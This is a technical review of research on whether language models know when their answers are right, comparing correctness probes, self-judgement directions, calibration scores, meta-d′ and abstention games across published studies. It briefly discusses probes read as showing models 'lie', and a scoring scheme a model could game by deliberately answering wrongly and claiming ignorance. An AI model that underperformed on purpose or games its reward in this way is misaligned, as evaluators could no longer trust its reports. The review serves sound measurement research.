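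| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels alone, predicting the verdict | Self-judgement direction, predicting the verdict | Correctness direction, predicting correctness | Correctness direction, predicting the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
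| Llama 3.1 8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.785 |
| OLMo 3 7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| OLMo 3 7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.559 |

In all eight tests, the direction derived from correctness labels alone tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. A direction that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5.

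The self-judgement direction predicted the verdict in every test (AUROC 0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness direction never predicted correctness (0.167 to 0.441). Among conflicts, the model has rejected every right answer and endorsed every wrong one, so the two labels are exact opposites and each AUROC in the last column is 1 minus the one before it. The correctness direction's low scores therefore mean that it did predict the verdict on the new questions, and for Qwen2.5-14B it did so slightly better than the self-judgement direction.

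Lu summarises each test by subtracting the correctness direction's AUROC for correctness from the self-judgement direction's AUROC for the verdict. The differences range from 0.138 to 0.761, and Lu concludes that only the self-judgement direction keeps its meaning on new questions. This measure makes the directions look more different than they are. If the two directions were identical and predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.8, the difference would still be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The results are strong evidence that both directions mostly follow the verdict, but weak evidence that the model has two separate signals.

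Even when Lu fitted and tested the directions on the same kind of question, the correctness direction predicted correctness in only one of eight cases, so the change of subject is not the main problem either. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where the correctness direction scored 0.693 and the self-judgement direction predicted the verdict on the same answers with 0.652, so the two signals can differ. Yet Llama's correctness direction from mathematics scored only 0.222 on the film questions.

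A direction designed to cancel out the verdict can still follow it if the correctness and self-judgement directions overlap. They don't overlap in the two-number example, where correctness and the verdict affect different numbers, but real directions can. Suppose the self-judgement direction is still (0, 3) but the correctness direction is (1, 1). The average gap between C and B along the correctness direction is its dot product with the self-judgement direction minus its dot product with itself, or 3 − 2 = 1, so the endorsed wrong answers in C score higher on average than the answers in B.

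One possible reason for the overlap is that the label records only yes or no. Suppose a model endorses right answers with probability 0.99 and wrong ones with probability 0.8. Comparing right and wrong answers among those it endorsed then also compares firm and weak endorsements.

Lu also ran an analysis that used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. This controls for question difficulty, which may differ between B and C because their conflicts mostly come from different questions. Along the correctness direction, right answers scored about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher than wrong ones when the verdict was held equal, and endorsed answers scored about 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than rejected ones when correctness was held equal. The direction kept some information about correctness on new questions, but the verdict had a larger effect on the score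 in every test.

### Controls and limits

Some simpler explanations do not account for the pattern. It remained after Lu removed whatever an answer's probability and length could predict, and random directions did not reproduce it. It also appeared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. For these questions, Lu inserted each option as if the model had chosen it.

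On those two sets, Lu also replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y. Each letter meant "correct" in one of two prompts, and Lu averaged the results. The pattern held, so it does not depend on the word "Yes" in the test labels, though the directions still came from yes/no judgements. Some of these comparisons included as few as four right answers that the model had rejected.

The evidence covers four models of at most 14 billion parameters, and only judgements the models made with some confidence. Excluding the less confident judgements widens the gap between endorsed and rejected answers, which probably biases the result towards the verdict. With all judgements included, the pattern appeared in 81% of the comparisons at individual layers, down from 90%.

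A difference between averages is also cruder than the trained classifiers in most probing studies, which can learn to ignore activations that vary for other reasons and so might do better on conflicts. Lu did not alter the activations along either direction, so the results do not show that the model uses these directions to reach its verdict.

Researchers should test a correctness probe on cases where the model's verdict is wrong before they call it a truth detector, but they can't assume it will fail. They can also compute its AUROC separately for answers the model endorses and answers it rejects. The verdict is constant within each group, so a probe that detects only the model's yes-or-no verdict would score 0.5.

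### What a self-judgement measures

Exactly half of the answers in each of Lu's samples are right, so a perfect judge would endorse half of them. The models endorsed anywhere from 19% (Qwen2.5-14B on films) to 84% (Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics). A model's self-judgement evidently depends a good deal on how readily the model endorses any answer.

This also affects how unusual the conflict cases are. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72% of its right answers about films, so rejected right answers are ordinary for that model. Qwen2.5-7B rejected only 7% of its right answers in mathematics, so those it rejected are more likely to be unusual in some way.

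A model may also endorse an answer because it has already committed to it. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o and presented them as a candidate's answers. Judging from their figures, Gemma endorsed roughly 30% of the plausible ones and about 1% of the unrelated ones, compared with 68% of its own errors. Commitment could explain the difference, but so could plausibility, since a model's own mistakes are presumably the wrong answers it finds most convincing.

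Fluency is a less convincing explanation. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability did not predict which answers the model would endorse (AUROC 0.48), but the model's stated confidence did (0.74). In Lu's conflicts, models endorsed the more probable answers in some tests and the less probable ones in others.

The model's verdict on its answer is largely settled before it is asked for one. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model sees the request to check it. Among wrong answers, this probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. A correctness probe that reads activations near the end of an answer could therefore easily learn the verdict by accident.

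Kumaran and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which replacing the answer's tokens with averages left the model barely able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single middle layer, brought back about 74% of this ability. Erasing the line break's activations in an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Lu read the activations at that last token, but the experiment does not show that the ability depends on Lu's self-judgement direction.

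If verdicts came only from habit or commitment, we wouldn't expect nearby activations to contain information about whether the model can do better. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked for a second answer. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. Its stated confidence and output probabilities did not predict which changes would succeed, but a probe at the line break predicted them weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the other measures. The researchers trained this probe separately from the one for the verdict, so the information may not affect the verdict even though it is in the same activations.

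Self-judgement is a fair label for whether a model stands by its answer, but not for what the model knows, because the judgement depends too much on the wording of the request and on the model's threshold for saying yes.

### Separate features for uncertainty and correctness

A correctness probe may also pick up the model's uncertainty. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for separate traces of uncertainty and correctness. These networks rewrite an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each is easier to interpret.

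They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Answers in the lowest quarter by entropy counted as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, and the middle half dropped out. Two comparisons then sorted the features:

- *Uncertainty features* are more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right ones.
- *Incorrectness features* are more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones.
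- *Confounded features* pass both tests.

For Llama, this gave 700 features for uncertainty alone, 255 for incorrectness alone and 102 confounded features. When Patel and colleagues turned off a single uncertainty feature, accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points. Turning off an incorrectness feature changed accuracy by only 0.03 points on average. Turning off 55 of the confounded features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21.

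Patel and colleagues conclude that models encode uncertainty and correctness separately, but their evidence is weakest for the incorrectness features. With a significance cutoff of 0.05 and no correction for multiple tests, hundreds of meaningless features out of ten thousand would pass by chance. When the researchers split the answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category, and most of the others became confounded. The features may have had no effect because many had little to do with errors.

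The gain from turning off confounded features is also less useful than it looks. With those features off, the model was far more certain but still wrong on 37% of the questions, so the change probably removed much justified doubt.

The incorrectness features predicted errors little better than chance, while three confounded features from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.79. Output entropy reached 0.81 without a probe. This fits Lu's finding that little information about correctness is left once the model's own verdict on its answer is held fixed. But a model can give an answer a high probability and still label it incorrect when prompted, so low entropy doesn't establish that the model would label the answer correct.

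### When a probe disagrees with the answer

In the early 2020s, several studies found that probes judged factual statements slightly more accurately than the models' own answers did. Some researchers took this to mean that models "lie", giving answers that their activations mark as false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models by today's standards. They described three kinds:

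- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept the word from earlier work but made no claim about intentions.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model and the probe do well on different questions.

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J's answers there were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The prompt may have worked badly, and Liu and colleagues expected a better one to change the result. Elsewhere, the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration on questions where the answer was uncertain.

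The model's answers also contained information that the probe lacked. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe was right 88.6% of the time, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5% accuracy.

Lu's cells suggest another explanation for cases where a probe disagrees with the model's answer and is right. If a model gives a wrong answer but would reject it when asked to check it, the answer belongs in cell D. A probe that detects only the model's verdict would correctly mark that answer wrong, without any information about the truth beyond that verdict.

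### Labelling whether the verdict is right

When a model's job is to check work, the label that matters is whether its verdict is right. It is 1 in cells A and D and 0 in B and C, so a model that correctly rejects a bad answer gets a 1. Lu's directions would not capture this label, because it cancels out in all three formulas.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used both this label and ordinary correctness. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge them, and used test suites to determine which programs were correct.

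Predictors of program correctness transferred fairly well from one benchmark to another, but largely because they detected which problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem. No predictor of whether the model's verdict was right transferred reliably between benchmarks.

Campos and colleagues used a method that did better between programming languages. They searched for a small part of the activations that controls the verdict by copying candidate parts from one program's run into another's and checking whether the verdict switched. A probe on that part alone predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right with an AUROC 0.09 higher than that of the model's output confidence. The advantage was not consistent on gpt-oss.

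Probes can succeed on one target and fail on a closely related one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probes detected a planted mistake in the earlier steps of a calculation almost perfectly, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

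## Scoring self-knowledge separately from accuracy

After choosing a label, researchers still need a score, and many scores rise simply because a model answers more questions correctly. Researchers haven't agreed on how to fix this, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds little consensus on how to assess metacognitive abilities. Most of the measures below use correctness as the label.

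### Calibration and discrimination

A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, somebody who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly overconfident on the wrong ones.

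The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

Lower is better. In this invented example, three models answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right.

| | Outcome | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers 1–5** | right | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
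| **Answers 6–8** | right | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| **Answers 9–10** | wrong | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.12 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |

For Model X, the Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. Model Z has the best Brier score because it is calibrated (three of its five answers at 0.6 confidence are right) and its confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Model Y has the worst Brier score, although its confidence identifies every error.

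Calibration matters to a user who relies on the number itself, for instance to decide whether an 80% chance is good enough to act on, while AUROC matters to a user who wants to know which answers to check first. AUROC is also closer to what researchers mean by self-knowledge, since a developer with some graded answers could fix Model Y by mapping 0.99 to a low number, but no mapping would help Model X.

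### Why easier questions raise the scores

Suppose Model X takes an easier test, answers 95% of the questions correctly and reports 0.95 confidence every time. Its Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.0475, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC stays at 0.5 in this case, but it depends on the mix of questions. In the earlier example with easier and harder questions, the perfect predictor scored about 0.75 on the two groups together, but it would score 0.5 on either group alone because it gives every question in a group the same number.

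Difficulty affects AUROC even when all the questions are of one kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why. Suppose a model must decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces an amount of internal evidence that varies at random but tends to be higher for positive sentences. The model answers "positive" if the evidence is above a cutoff, and its confidence grows with the distance from the cutoff. The measure d′ is the gap between the average evidence for positive and negative sentences, in standard deviations.

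If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread and the cutoff lies halfway between the averages, a model that uses its evidence perfectly gets these results:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |

Self-monitoring is perfect in both rows, so the higher AUROC on the easier task is not evidence of better self-knowledge. This is Servajean and Servajean's main objection to using AUROC to compare models.

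### Meta-d′

Psychologists correct for this by measuring confidence on the same scale as the task. They compute d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

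Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Suppose the model with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of only 0.66. In the table, an ideal observer gets this AUROC with a d′ of 1, so meta-d′ is about 1 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. Researchers normally fit meta-d′ to the full table of ratings instead of reading it off the AUROC. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. A ratio below 1 means they lose some of it, and a ratio above 1 is possible if the model gains information between answering and rating.

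The method assumes that the evidence is roughly normally distributed, that answers and confidence draw on the same evidence, and that the task offers two choices. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero. Servajean and Servajean warn that recent studies have challenged the old view that the ratio is unaffected by task ability or a general tendency towards high confidence.

The study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with 10,000 or 20,000 trials each. All the ratios were between 0.5 and 1. On judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, the models had similar d′ values, but DeepSeek's ratio was 0.16 lower than GPT-5's and 0.20 lower than Mistral's. On detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other two, but the evidence for a meaningful difference in ratio was inconclusive.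 A model can evidently be much better at a task without being clearly better at judging its own answers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, applied a similar ratio to eight multiple-choice datasets. They paired each right option with each wrong one to make two-choice questions, and asked each question with the options in both orders. The average ratio across three ways of measuring confidence was 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for LLaMA2-70B. The choice of confidence measure mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when asked for its confidence and 0.72 when the researchers used agreement between samples. Steyvers and Peters similarly report that confidence based on token probabilities usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

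Wang and colleagues argue that their method separates self-monitoring from task ability, citing as evidence that its results barely change between datasets. For GPT-3.5, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 0.01 for the ratio but between 0.29 and 0.73 for AUROC.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks. Eight AUROCs between 0.5 and 1 can't have a coefficient of variation above about 0.4, so a higher value means that some of the AUROCs were well below guessing or that the calculation used something else. The ratio is also suspiciously stable. GPT-4's ratio for directly stated confidence stayed between 0.358 and 0.368 across subjects from mathematics to business ethics. Some of the datasets contain only about 100 original questions, so chance alone would normally produce larger differences. The ratio may be stable only because it hardly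 responds to anything.

### Free-form answers

When a model has to name the director of a film, there are no two alternatives from which to compute d′. Treating right and wrong answers as the two alternatives doesn't work, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio stays near 1 however well or badly the model monitors itself. An earlier version of the study reported such ratios, which turned out instead to follow almost exactly how much confidence varies among wrong answers compared with right ones (rank correlation 0.95).

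Turning free-form questions into two-choice ones would make d′ meaningful again, but it changes the task, since picking out a name is easier than recalling it. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence removes:

information about correctness in the confidence / entropy of correctness.

For Model Z in the invented example, each answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. An observer who sees the confidence is certain about half of the answers and has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each of the rest, which averages 0.49 bits over all the answers. The confidence therefore removes 0.24 of the 0.72 bits, so the score is 0.33. Model X scores 0 and Model Y scores 1.

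This works for any kind of question, but it only partly replaces the meta-d′ ratio, because it adjusts for how often the model is right and not for how much information the model had to judge its answers with. In Cacioli's tests, it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

Those tests covered 224,000 answers from four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Earlier versions of the study reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. This finding came largely from a faulty grader, which failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences and missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence weakened from −1 to −0.80 on TriviaQA,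 which is still weak evidence with only four models, and it was zero on Natural Questions.

Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy would improve if each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy rose by 26 points for the Llama base model, from 47.8% to 74.0%, and by 17 points for Gemma, from 62.7% to 80.1%. But a more accurate model has less room to improve. A perfect confidence signal would have raised the base model by 48 points and Gemma by 37, so the base model achieved 55% of its possible gain and Gemma 47%. The instruction-tuned version of Llama gained 24 points, from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is less than the base model gained but a larger share of the possible gain, at 59%.

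### Asking whether the model knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, also reject meta-d′ for free-form questions. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer to that question. They then compute

type-2 d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong).

The table shows their results for three commercial models on TriviaQA. The "yes" rates follow from other percentages in the study.

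| | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Reply matches result | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT 5.2** | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Gemini's replies matched its results most often, but mainly because it was usually right and nearly always answered "yes". All three models would have had a higher match rate if they had answered "yes" every time. Type-2 d′ removes most of this effect and gives GPT and Claude nearly equal scores, although Claude was much more likely to answer "no".

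However, type-2 d′ does not correct for difficulty, so it can still rise when the questions are easier for a model. It also assumes a normal distribution, which a single pair of "yes" rates can't confirm. Park and colleagues therefore also checked some of their results with AUROC.

They mainly wanted to improve the score through training. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, tested each copy, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", 1 point for any answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". If the score had depended only on whether the "yes" or "no" matched the answer's correctness, a copy could have earned full marks by answering wrongly on purpose and claiming ignorance.

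Qwen2.5-1.5B's type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy barely changed, from 42.9% to 41.9%. This is good evidence that training improved its self-reports. Qwen2.5-3B reached 1.02, the highest score in the study, but its accuracy also rose, from 35.7% to 51.2%, so its result is harder to interpret.

A model might still answer "yes" whenever a question contains familiar names. To rule this out, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of invented facts, then applied the same training on ordinary trivia. Type-2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy was about 51% before and after. They conclude that the model refers to its own internal state.

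The 0.65 may be based on only a handful of replies. In the same test, the share of replies that matched the result fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, barely above what the model would get by always saying "no". If the formula describes all the answers together, these numbers are consistent only if the model said "yes" to roughly one question in a thousand.

Park and colleagues also argue that a model can hallucinate less without having better metacognition. A model that can look up documents makes fewer errors because it has more information, even if its sense of its own reliability hasn't changed. Rescaling a model's probabilities can improve calibration without changing anything inside the model, and a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge by giving lower confidence on questions that look hard. The argument is sound, and it also applies to their own method. They did not compare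 the trained models with a classifier that sees only the question, so some of the gains on ordinary trivia could come from learning which questions look hard.

### Withdrawing an answer

A model's decisions can also provide evidence of self-knowledge. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items from six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model could keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, and could bet on it or decline to bet. The main score is

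withdrawal rate for wrong answers − withdrawal rate for right answers.

A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers and scored −1 percentage point. GPT-5.4 scored +28, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at +39.

The difference is easy to understand, but when a model is accurate, it can depend on very few wrong answers. In the area that tested executive functions, Sonnet got 97.7% of 88 items right, so it made only two errors. Its score there was +93, which contributed nearly half of its average. Without that area, its average would be +26.

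Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted, but the study's correlation between the two is 0.16, which suggests they are nearly unrelated. The paper also cites as support an inverse pattern in the earlier version of the signal detection study, but that pattern mostly disappeared after Cacioli corrected the labels.

### Delegating a question

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models act on their confidence when they aren't asked to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model sees examples of how well a teammate answers questions. It can then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. A good player gives the teammate the questions it would probably get wrong itself.

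Ackerman had first collected each model's answers in a separate test, so he could compare its decisions with its earlier results. He also controlled for signs of difficulty in the question, such as its topic and length. Across 17 model versions and four question sets, the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. (A partial correlation measures the link that remains after such controls, and 1 is the maximum.)

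The result depends on the label. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of a model's earlier answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Entropy is better for testing whether models act on the uncertainty they have, because a confident error doesn't count against them, while correctness is better for finding out whether delegation helps the team.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Signs of difficulty often predicted the models' decisions to delegate at least as well as their own uncertainty did, and some of these signs were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. When the models chose to answer a question themselves, nearly 30%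 of their answers differed from those they gave in the first test.

### Answering under a penalty

Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores 79 on average, so such a benchmark rewards guessing over abstaining.

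Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can therefore expect

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points if it answers. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. In the example with 100 questions, guessing now gives an average score of 70 + 9 − 63 = 16, so abstaining is much better.

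For the four invented questions, the expected scores for answering with one random sample are:

| | Chance of a match with the reference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 1.0 | +1 |
| **Q2** | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| **Q3** | 0 | −3 |
| **Q4** | 0.3 | −1.8 |

A model with an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty should answer Q1 and abstain on Q2. It would answer Q3 confidently and lose 3 points, because the rule scores decisions against the truth. The answer to Q4 gets a negative score only because its reference list is incomplete. With a complete list it would earn +1, so the penalty makes a grading mistake lower the score by more than before.

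A single threshold tests only whether a model correctly judges its chance of being right to be above or below 0.75. Repeating the test with several values of *t* would show whether the model answers fewer questions as the penalty for mistakes rises, and whether it skips the ones it is most likely to get wrong. The total score still depends on accuracy, so it can't measure self-knowledge by itself.

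Other payoffs need the same arithmetic before interpreting a model's choices. In the sixth area of the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, a right answer earns full credit, or half credit if the model asks for a hint, and declining earns a quarter. Even if a hint guaranteed success, a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the items directly and earned 91% of the available credit, so it must have been right on about nine items in ten. Answering almost everything directly was therefore probably the best strategy, although Cacioli interprets it as a failure to adjust to difficulty.

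### Refusals and training policy

Whether a model refuses depends on both its estimate of its uncertainty and the threshold at which it refuses. Training can change the threshold without changing the model's self-knowledge.

Large differences in behaviour between models are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers across five areas of the battery, although all its answers were correct in four of them. DeepSeek V3.2 kept 97.8% of its answers in the area that tested calibration. In Ackerman's game, some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every example correctly. GPT-5 was the most extreme case, and nearly all the tests of OpenAI's models showed a bias towards answering. Ackerman suspects that this bias comes from how OpenAI trains its models.

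A model can also fail to abstain when repeated sampling would easily reveal its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Labeling by refusals would mark the model as confident on this question, even though its answers varied with every sample.

The prompt can also move the threshold. When Servajean and Servajean told three models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if it was wrong, all three shifted their choices in the appropriate direction. A raw refusal rate therefore reflects such instructions as well as self-knowledge. A more informative measure compares the refusal rate on questions the model gets right when it has to answer with the rate on questions it gets wrong. Those answers have to be collected in a separate run.
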